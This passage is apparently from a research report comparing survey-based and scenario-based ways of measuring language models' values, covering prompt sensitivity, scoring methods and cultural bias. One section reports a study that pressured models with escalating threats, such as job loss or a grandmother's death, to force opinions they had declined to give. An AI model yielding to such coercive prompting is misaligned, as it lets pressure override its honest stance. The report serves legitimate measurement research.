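# Asking language models about their values versus inferring norms from narratives

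## What separates top-down from bottom-up elicitation of a model's values?

People ask large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, for advice about careers, relationships and politics. This advice gives some priorities more weight than others, and researchers measure those priorities in two main ways. In top-down methods, they ask the model directly about values, usually with items (single questions or statements) from surveys that social scientists wrote for people. In bottom-up methods, they start from a scenario (any concrete situation, such as a short story, a moral dilemma or a user's request for help) and infer values or norms from what the model writes or chooses.

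The World Values Survey (WVS), a recurring cross-national survey, asks people whether they agree that "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time". King's College London's *what the world thinks about work* reports that 82% of respondents in China agree, against 39% in France. A researcher can ask a model the same question and compare its answer with these figures. The researcher can also give the model a story in which a father works through every day of a family holiday and comes home to a promotion, and ask which norm is at stake. A model that disagreed with the survey statement might reply that it is wrong to neglect one's children for work, or that it is admirable to provide for one's family. Both replies are compatible with its survey answer, though the second fits slightly less well, so the researcher cannot tell from that answer alone which to expect.

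### Values, norms and personas

A value is a broad priority, such as security or benevolence, that applies across situations. A norm is a rule about what people should or should not do in a kind of situation. For example, "Hard work matters" is a value, while "Nobody should answer work email at a family dinner" is a norm. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) similarly holds that values transcend specific actions and situations, while norms usually refer to them.

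Studies of language models distinguish the two terms less strictly. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the norms in film plots. They quote separate definitions of the terms in a footnote but say they largely ignore the difference. In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic's study of conversations with its own Claude models, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. Using that definition, they found 3,307 values in a sample from February 2025, most of it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them, "healthy boundaries", appears disproportionately often when users want relationship advice. A consideration tied that closely to one kind of conversation is weaker than a value in Schwartz's sense, so a reader who sees that a model "values" something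 needs to know which definition the study uses.

A model's stated values are those it claims when someone asks about them, while its expressed values are those a researcher infers from its advice, choices or text when nobody asked about values. Neither term implies that anything inside the model resembles human conviction. Huang and colleagues limit their claims to observable patterns in responses. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) write in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* that models do not hold values in the psychological sense that people do, although their outputs may consistently support or contradict human values.

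A persona is the character a model presents in its answers, and it is stable if its traits persist across prompts and tasks. Much of the case for bottom-up methods depends on this idea. Liu and colleagues consider surveys reasonable for people because the values people report are largely consistent with how they live, allowing for the wish to look good. Language models, they write, have no consistent persona, so the same inference fails. Their study assumes this claim and does not test it. The first author's thesis on the same project, *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o’s social norm biases* (Liu, 2025), is more careful, stating only that it is unclear whether models' stated beliefs correspond to their slant in real tasks.

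### Two distinctions under one pair of labels

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" conflate two choices that a researcher can make independently. One is whether to ask a model about its values directly or infer them from something else. The other is whether to fix the value categories beforehand or discover them in the answers.

Surveys ask direct questions with fixed categories. For instance, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asks models World Values Survey questions in three languages and compares their answers with those of people in five countries. But a direct question can also leave the categories open. *Beyond Human Norms* (2024) sets aside the lists of values that social scientists drew up for people, asks models for words that describe their own values, and builds a value system from those words.

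Indirect methods can also be top-down or bottom-up. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collect models' replies to safety-test prompts. An annotator model (a language model that labels another model's text) then scores the replies on a given list of values, such as Schwartz's. This method doesn't ask the model about its values, but the categories are set before any replies are collected. Liu and colleagues supply no value or list of values when they ask which norms a film plot brings to mind.

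| | Categories fixed beforehand | Categories discovered in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question** | Putting WVS items to a model | Asking a model to list words for its values |
| **Indirect question** | Scoring a model's free text against Schwartz values | Collecting norms from stories |

Evidence from people shows why the rows should be treated separately. In its pilot, *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, asked about "political freedom" both by name and through a scenario. Many respondents chose "not very important" options when the question named the value, but endorsed it more strongly when a scenario described it. Only the directness of the question changed. The project attributes the difference to respondents' unfamiliarity with the term, not to rejection of the idea. This complicates the argument about personas. If vocabulary alone can produce a gap between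 people's stated and expressed values, a similar gap in a model does not by itself prove that the model has no stable character.

The columns are less permanent than the rows, because a list that one study discovers becomes a fixed list for the next. Ye and colleagues take both steps in one paper. They extract values from a large body of model-written text, remove near-duplicates, and score 693 subjects (33 models, each under 21 profiling prompts) on the remaining values. They then reduce the list to five factors using principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which many scores vary together: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Anyone can now score a new model against those five, just as they would against Schwartz's ten. But who wrote the list doesn't change whether a study asks models directly. Ye and colleagues make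 roughly this complaint about *Beyond Human Norms*, whose word collection they consider prone to response bias even though the models chose the words.

### Competing uses of the terms

Friedman and colleagues call an analysis top-down if it works with a closed set of values, and bottom-up if it extracts themes that nobody listed in advance. Surveys are top-down by this definition, and so is their own classifier, which decides whether a passage of text resonates with a value statement, contradicts it or does neither. They point out that the World Values Survey asks about trust in the World Health Organization but cannot reasonably include an item on every institution and technology, so a closed list will always leave some topics out.

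Liu and colleagues, by contrast, compare two methods that differ in both directness and openness. Their top-down method uses a direct question with a fixed scale, and their bottom-up method uses an indirect question with open categories. They also distinguish their work from studies that start with a prescribed norm and have a model write a story around it, which would be indirect but not open. If the bottom-up method does better in this kind of comparison, the advantage could come from its indirectness or its openness, and the label "bottom-up" does not distinguish between them.

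An older use comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that act morally. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, trace it to a 2005 scheme by Allen, Smit and Wallach. A top-down system there starts from existing human knowledge, such as an ethical theory, which programmers translate into rules. A bottom-up system learns from labelled examples, and a hybrid combines the two. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, still use the terms this way, and give as their bottom-up example Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million human moral judgments. These are recipes for construction. A laboratory could build a model bottom-up in this sense and then measure it top-down with a questionnaire. (Even "elicitation" shifts its meaning here. In Alizadeh and colleagues' paper,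 a model assigns mutually consistent labels to moral claims and then trains on its own labels.)

This report classifies methods by the rows of the table. Top-down elicitation means asking a model directly about its values, usually with a fixed questionnaire. Bottom-up elicitation means starting from concrete situations and inferring values or norms from what the model says or chooses. Asking for a list of value words therefore counts as top-down, and scoring free text against Schwartz values counts as bottom-up, although Friedman and colleagues would classify both the other way round. The report uses the rows because the main dispute is whether a model's claims about its values carry over to the cases it handles.

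### Why a list of values does not settle a verdict

Even if a survey yielded a correct list of a model's values, it would leave open what the model will judge right in the story of the father and his laptop. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on evaluating moral reasoning, distinguishes two problems behind this.

The moral value problem is whether a model's outputs reflect human moral values. The task is to predict, for a moral question *q* and a population *π*, the distribution *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*) of the judgments *j* that members of the population would give. The moral norm problem is whether a model can identify and apply the principles that lead from values to a judgment. Here the task is to take a question *q* and a moral theory *T* and produce a judgment *j* with a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant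 features of the case. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might predict exactly how many people in France would disapprove of the father but be unable to give a sound argument for disapproval, or it might validly derive a judgment from a theory that most people would reject as a verdict on the case.

The main illustration is concern about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian holds that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate agent would do. All three care about harm and would say so on a questionnaire, but they can still disagree about a particular case. Similarly, equality, equity, proportionality and procedural justice all count as fairness, but they divide the same goods differently.

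The distinction between top-down and bottom-up methods does not match the distinction between the value problem and the norm problem. Kierans and colleagues place many dilemma tests under the value problem because those tests score a model by how well its answers match people's. The same reasoning applies to norms inferred from stories. When annotators from a country rate whether a model's rule is accurate for that country, they check a prediction about what a population accepts. "Norm" in work on stories means a social norm, whereas Kierans and colleagues mean a moral principle and its correct application. A model can name a social norm without being able to identify a moral principle and apply it correctly.

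The paper offers an argument and a review of benchmarks, with no new measurements. It concedes that the field has no shared reference data for moral norms, so each benchmark uses its own rules and scores are hard to compare. Its sharpest criticism is that the LLM Ethics Benchmark of 2025 does not measure moral reasoning as the benchmark itself defines it. That definition includes applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but the benchmark scores models with categories from a psychological theory of what people care about.

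### Reliability and validity

That complaint is about validity, one of the two standards that psychologists apply to any test. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A kitchen scale that adds 200 grams to everything is reliable but not valid. A scale whose needle jumps at random is not reliable, so no single reading from it is worth much.

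In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) test a model's reliability by changing the prompt and counting how many answers stay the same. They reword the items, reverse the order of the answer options, or end the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. They note that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

Random error in a measure weakens its correlations with everything else. If the outcome it should predict is free of error, the highest observable correlation is the square root of the measure's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which can show a correlation of at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63, however close the true relationship is. (Established human questionnaires usually reach reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.) If both measures are noisy, the ceiling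 is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two methods that each have a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate at 0.40 at most, even when they measure exactly the same thing. Weak agreement between a survey and a set of scenarios may mean that the model is inconsistent, or only that both instruments are noisy.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods meant to measure the same thing give the same result. Jung and colleagues also use the term for correlations that theory predicts between related traits, such as sexism and racism. Ecological validity is the degree to which a score matches behaviour in realistic tasks. Jung and colleagues found convergent but not ecological validity when they gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores related to one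 another much as they do in people, but they did not match what the models did when they wrote reference letters, recommended neighbourhoods or gave advice. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more sexist or racist behaviour in these tasks.

Bottom-up methods have to meet the same standards. Human reviewers found that the values Huang and colleagues extracted accurately represented the conversations in 98.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels fit those conversations, but it doesn't show that the same values would appear in different ones. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns WVS topics into scenarios with two options, and 296 of its 300 test scenarios passed a quality check by two people and one language model. Sixty-five Vietnamese respondents answered both the original WVS questions and the matching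 scenarios. For six of the ten constructs, their direct answers and scenario choices showed a statistically significant relationship on at least one test. The other four may have failed because the sample was small, because the scenarios didn't capture the intended construct, or because people answer abstract and concrete questions differently.

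## How does a direct value survey of a language model work?

In a direct value survey, researchers choose a questionnaire, turn its items into prompts, score the model's answers and compare the scores with those of human respondents. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

### Choosing a questionnaire

| Questionnaire | What the respondent does | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
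| World Values Survey (WVS) | Answers questions on topics from religion to trust in the police | Single attitudes, or a position on two cultural dimensions |
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire | Rates 57 short statements from 1 to 6 | 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, second version (MFQ-2) | Rates 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity |
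| Moral Foundations Vignettes | Rates how wrong an act is, from 0 to 4, in 116 one-sentence scenes | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty |

The last two rows draw on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about morality. Liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly. The vignettes are partly bottom-up, because the respondent judges a concrete act, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. But psychologists set the scale and matched each act to a foundation in advance, so researchers can use the results like those of any other questionnaire.

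### Turning items into prompts

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) describe a survey procedure that others have since reused. The paper's later version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each prompt begins with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question, its response scale, and an instruction to reply with a number and no reasons. The team adjusted these instructions for each question until the models reliably returned only an answer.

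That opening sentence asks for an average person's answer, which may differ from the model's own. Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, borrowed a different prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It tells the model that its creators gave it a certain personality style and asks how well each statement reflects that style. So a paper on a model's "values" may have measured how the model describes a typical person, how it describes its creators' intentions, or which values it claims as its own. A model could give different answers in each case without contradicting itself.

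The researcher also has to decide whether to send the items together or one at a time. Hyland and colleagues tried both, with 300 runs each, and checked the results with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that is high when answers to items for the same value rise and fall together across respondents. When all 57 items were in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached an alpha of 0.60, but none did when each item had its own prompt. Separate prompts share no memory, so the answers grouped into one "run" are independent random draws, and alpha will be close to zero however coherent the model is. The low alphas therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the model needs surrounding context to answer coherently. The high alphas from the single prompt may also be partly due to the model matching its later answers to its earlier ones.

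### Getting a number out

The simplest way to score an item is to read the number in the model's reply. Some providers also reveal how probable each answer was, which yields a finer score. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) took the three most probable ratings and added them up, each weighted by its probability:

*E* = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃

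Suppose a model gives the rating 3 a probability of 0.7, the rating 4 a probability of 0.2 and the rating 2 a probability of 0.1. The score is the weighted average, 2.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.1, whereas recording only the most likely answer would give 3. Kirgis could calculate the score this way for xAI's models and for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. For the rest, he averaged ten replies, which gives a rougher estimate of the same quantity.

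How often to repeat a question depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Tao and colleagues set it to 0, which makes answers nearly deterministic. They varied the wording instead, using ten versions with phrases such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen". Hyland and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and ran the questionnaire 700 times. The averages settled after 150 to 200 runs, and the standard error (the spread of the answers divided by the square root of the number of runs) fell below 0.03 at around 300.

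### Handling refusals

Some models don't answer some survey questions. Tao and colleagues recorded refusals as blanks. In their study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, and only on the questions about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. When a reply didn't contain 57 valid numbers, Hyland and colleagues logged the failure and sent the questionnaire again.

Refusals can also remove a model from the comparison. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models on Tao's ten items. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B declined the items on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. Cultures differ sharply on these topics, so the missing answers are not a random subset. Rewording an item to avoid a refusal can also make it less reliable. After AceGPT refused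 one item in the survey's original wording, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead, and the item became the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the original wording, it ranked sixth in reliability.

### Scoring Schwartz values

People use rating scales differently. Some call nearly everything important, while others rarely go above the middle. Schwartz's theory concerns priorities, so researchers remove this habit by subtracting the respondent's mean over all items from the mean for each value:

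centred score = mean for the value − mean over all items

If a respondent's overall mean is 4.6, subtracting that mean turns a benevolence score of 5.5 into a centred score of +0.9 and a power score of 2.8 into −1.8. This respondent clearly ranks helping others above controlling them. If a model rates everything near 5.4 and also scores 5.5 on benevolence, its centred score is only +0.1. The two look equally benevolent in the raw scores, but the model hardly ranks benevolence above anything else.

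In Hyland and colleagues' single-prompt runs, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for tolerance and for dominance over others were almost four points apart. To compare the model with people, they centred its scores and compared them with centred medians from 49 cultural groups. Centring subtracts the overall mean from each score, which hides how high the ratings were overall. A model that rates every item 6 and one that rates every item 3 both end up with a row of zeros. Centring also makes the scores depend on one another, since a higher rating for one value raises the mean and so lowers the centred scores of the others.

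### Placing a model on the cultural map

Many WVS studies reduce the answers to a point on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity, gender equality and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. Ten survey items determine the position: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, attitudes to homosexuality and to abortion, national pride, and two short indices of post-materialism and autonomy.

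Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews in the WVS and its European counterpart. They standardised each answer by subtracting the human mean and dividing by the human standard deviation, and ran a principal component analysis. Its first two components, PC1 and PC2, are weighted sums of the ten standardised answers. The official formula then turns them into coordinates:

*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
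*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average over its respondents. To place a model, the team standardised its answers with the human means and standard deviations, applied the human weights and the same formula, and averaged the results over the ten wordings. The model's answers therefore don't affect the axes. The two components account for 39% of the variation in human answers, so two models can occupy the same point and still answer many items differently.

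### The Western lean

The early surveys found that OpenAI's models answered most like people in rich Western countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave the seventh wave of the WVS to a model they call only "GPT", collected 1,000 answers per question, and compared 262 variables with data from 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and far from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Its answers correlated less with a nation's average answers the further that nation was culturally from the United States (*r* = −0.70, across 49 nations). But GPT was also an outlier on two further components of the data, so even the Western countries nearest to it were not especially close.

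Tao and colleagues found that when the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the cultural map. All five models they tested leaned towards self-expression, but the models differed on the traditional-secular axis and showed no trend over time. When the prompt described a person born and living in a given country, GPT-4o's average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

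These models are now old, but Nguyen and Ahmad found the same lean when they tested twelve models. The ten that they could place all fell on the self-expression side. Most of the twelve were small or dated by 2026, but the group included Claude Sonnet 4.6, at (1.28, 0.39). GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the reference point of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the original study. The models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the vertical axis, so the lean replicates along only one axis. Exact positions are much less reliable. In 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, the variation from random sampling and rewording exceeded the spread between models, and a change of tone in the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units. The two maps also differ slightly because Nguyen and Ahmad ran their component analysis on the averages of 88 countries, while Tao's team used individual respondents.

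Two other papers from 2026 report similar results with newer models. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical person, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the map. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used personal dilemmas instead of survey items and found that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all leaned more individualist than WVS respondents, although the pattern reversed for Japan.

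It is not yet clear why the models lean towards self-expression. Tao and colleagues suggest English prompts, skewed training text or the values of American developers as possible causes. Chinese models in the 2026 replication also lean this way, which is some evidence against the training-data explanation. But the prompts there were all in English too, and Chinese developers may also train on a great deal of Western text.

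### Moral foundations surveys in 2025

Kirgis gave the 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample published in 2015. The models ranked the kinds of violation roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The widest gap was on loyalty. At most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline.

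Because the baseline is American, the comparison shows a liberal slant in American terms and can't show a Western one. The baseline is also a decade older than the newest models, so some of the gap could reflect change among Americans. The foundations didn't correlate in the models quite as the theory predicts. Scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity rose together, as they do in people, but care scores were only weakly related to fairness and rose with sanctity and authority. Kirgis suspects that all the companies train their models to avoid toxic output, whichever foundation it violates. If so, a model's high care score may partly measure avoidance of toxic output.

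Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the MFQ-2 to test whether open-weight models can stand in for people from 19 cultures. He took a small and a large model from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, named a culture in the prompt, and collected 50 sets of answers for each pairing of model and culture as a "synthetic population". Qwen2.5 7B came closest to the human data, with an average difference of 0.817, and Mistral 7B was furthest away at 3.487. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen did worse than the 7B one.

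These figures should be read with caution. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5, so none can exceed 4, yet he reports 4.335 for one model's portrayal of Japan. He also lists the older theory's foundations, including liberty, although the MFQ-2 has no liberty scale and divides fairness into equality and proportionality. His claim that the models flattened cultural differences is easier to accept because it fits what a much larger study found.

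*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the study in which Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari used moral-foundations data from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate the average person's answers in each country, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere, even when prompted in local languages. These tests measure how models estimate other people's values, so they are evidence about stereotypes and only indirectly about a model's own stated values.

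### Model answers vary less than human answers

If a researcher asks one model 1,000 times how important religion is, most of the answers will be the same, whereas the answers of 1,000 people in one country will cover the whole scale. Abels and colleagues measured this spread with normalised variance, which is the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, and found that the models' answers varied much less than people's answers in the World Values Survey (WVS).

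If half a country's respondents rate a policy 1 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 2.5. A model that only ever answers 2 or 3 can match that average without giving the same answer as anyone in the country. A model can also appear on the cultural map where no country does, because a country's position averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model's may come from one extreme answer repeated many times.

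Significance tests also become misleading. When Hyland and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to adopt a conformist persona, its score for following rules differed from the human median with a *t* value of 268, where about 3 would have been significant. But *t* grows with the number of runs, which the researcher chooses, and with the uniformity of the answers. A value of 268 mainly shows that 300 runs measured the model's average very precisely. To judge whether the gap is large, one would compare it with the spread among people. In Münker's study, Llama 3.3 70B varied so little on some items that he couldn't compute the test at all.

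Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but only by adding randomness. GPT-4o-mini's average standard deviation rose from 0.41 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.63 at 1.5, but no setting corresponds to a human population. A high temperature can also shift the average. If a model almost always picks 1 on a four-point scale, its average is close to 1, but raising the temperature evens out the probabilities and moves the average towards 2.5. Abels and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the options so that the spread grows while the average stays the same. They choose the amount of spread using human answers to other questions, so the added diversity comes from the survey data rather than the model.

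### The case for surveys

The main advantage of a survey is that a model's answers can be compared with people's. Without the World Values Survey (WVS), a researcher could report that a model rates the importance of God at 3 out of 10, but not whether that rating is typical of Sweden, Jordan or any other country. Atari and colleagues note that people's WVS answers also predict outcomes such as corruption and electoral fraud, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same link between a model's answers and its behaviour.

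Surveys also take little work, since ten items in ten wordings require only 100 short prompts and no annotator has to interpret the replies. Standard items let different teams check one another's results, as the 2026 replication did for GPT-4o, and track a company's models over the years. It takes little more than a survey like this to support a claim such as "under this prompt, GPT-4o answers more like Finns than like Jordanians."

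The same openness creates a risk that human surveys don't have. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model psychometrics* that a model's training data may have included the test items, so its answers may reproduce memorized patterns. This risk is especially high for questionnaires that researchers have used and discussed for decades.

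## Do survey answers change with the wording and format of the question?

One World Values Survey item asks how important religion is in the respondent's life and offers four options, from "very important" to "not at all important". A researcher can change the item's wording or format without changing its content. If the model's answer reports a value of its own, most of these changes should not affect the answer.

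| What the researcher changes | What should happen if the answer reports a value |
|---|---|
| Order or labels of the options | The model picks the same option |
| Paraphrase of the question | The model picks the same option |
| Forced choice instead of a free answer | The choice matches the view in the free text, and a neutral model shows no consistent leaning |
| Option probabilities instead of generated text | Both favour the same option |
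| Language of the prompt | The model picks the same option |
| Whom the model speaks for | The answer changes only if the prompt asks for somebody else's view |

### Option order

Suppose a survey asks a model how important religion is, on a four-point scale, and the model always picks the first option. It scores 1 when "very important" comes first and 4 when the order is reversed and "not at all important" comes first. Its average is 2.5, as it would be on every four-point item asked in both orders, because its answers depend only on position. That average could be mistaken for a moderate opinion about religion.

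A second model might answer 2 half the time and 3 half the time, whatever the order, which also averages 2.5. But half the difference between the average answers in the two orders is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for the first model and 0 for the second.

Some small models' answers depend heavily on the order of the options. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, summarises its team's earlier tests of nine models. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often in last place as in first.

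Larger models' answers shift as well. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Both changes significantly altered the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. A shift that large could change which country a model appears to resemble.

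### Paraphrase and forced choice

The best-known early evidence comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues' *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). In January 2024 they put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to up to ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The test, an online questionnaire with no neutral option, places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis.

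When the prompt listed the options but didn't require a choice, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion and 63% argued both sides. The instructions were then made increasingly forceful, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 mostly did not. Llama 2 answered under mild pressure but stopped when the threats began. A survey that forces a choice can therefore assign a political position to a model that would normally decline to take one.

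Paraphrasing the prompt also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the compass when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Those positions are farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the test's own 2020 map. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B to 14, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass in all ten.

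Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked these two models for short texts, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On roughly a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. The team describes the result as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers, but because all the changes went in one direction, they may instead reflect a general tendency to agree in multiple choice or disagree in free text.

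A missing neutral option can also create a preference. Earlier work had GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some nationalities. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

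This weakens the claim of a deep bias, but it doesn't prove that the model weighs all lives equally, because the midpoint itself attracts answers. In the tests that *QSTN* summarises, 67% of models picked the middle category significantly more often on a five-point scale, and 89% did on an eleven-point scale. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that shows only when it has to choose, or the forced choice may have produced it.

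### Reading the answer off the model

Even with a fixed prompt, researchers can extract a model's answer in several ways. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on 206 World Values Survey questions. It tested open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters: Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5.

The first method looks at the probability of each option's label, such as "A", as the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The second scores the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The third samples ten replies and counts the options chosen:

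label: *p*ᵢ = probability of label *i* ÷ sum over all labels
sequence: *p*ᵢ = (1/perplexityᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ(1/perplexityⱼ)
text: *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/10

The team used three prompt styles: a plain question, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that first showed an unrelated worked example about animals. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with other labels, such as numbers. For each pair of versions, they measured the share of questions on which the favoured answer changed (the mismatch rate) and the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

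No method was stable. When answers were read from label probabilities, changing the prompt style altered the favoured answer on 60% of questions for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, 22% for the 70B version and 14% for Qwen2.5 72B. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to option order and labels. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a space in front of it rather than on "A" alone, and looking up the wrong version could change more than half the answers.

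The sequence method was the steadiest overall, but part of its advantage may come from the arithmetic. Suppose label "A" has a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1, and each label is followed by three tokens that are certain once the label is given. The geometric means over the four tokens are 0.9^¼ ≈ 0.97 and 0.1^¼ ≈ 0.56, which become 63% and 37% after rescaling. This brings the options closer together, so the effect of any change in the prompt will look smaller. The lower mismatch rates for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral are better evidence that the method is steadier, because this kind of rescaling wouldn't by itself change which option is most probable.

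Stability alone is also a poor goal. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so they tested whether the answers moved when they should. When the prompt named one of six countries, from the United States to Egypt, the probabilities generally moved closer to that country's survey answers. Label probabilities usually improved most, while the generated text of Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed, so a researcher who read only the text would have missed much of the response. However, the probabilities add up to one because the researcher discards every other continuation, and *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) warns that what remains may not be a usable distribution of answers.

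The last test compared the models' survey answers with their ratings of actions. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday situations with two opposing actions. In one, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or looks for a nearby care home. The tested models rated each action separately. Most correlations between these ratings and the survey answers lay between 0.2 and 0.4, and several of the weaker models showed no significant relationship or a negative one. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ratings. Noise in both measures lowers the correlations, but correcting for option bias raised Qwen2.5 72B's correlation only from 0.35 to 0.40. The ratings are also answers to direct requests, so the test can't show what the models would do unprompted.

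### Prompt language and whom the model speaks for

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic and Jordan. One prompt contained only the translated question. For Jordan, the others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

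They compared each answer *R* with the model's answer *B* to the plain English question and with the human answers *H*, where *d* is a distance from 0 to 1:

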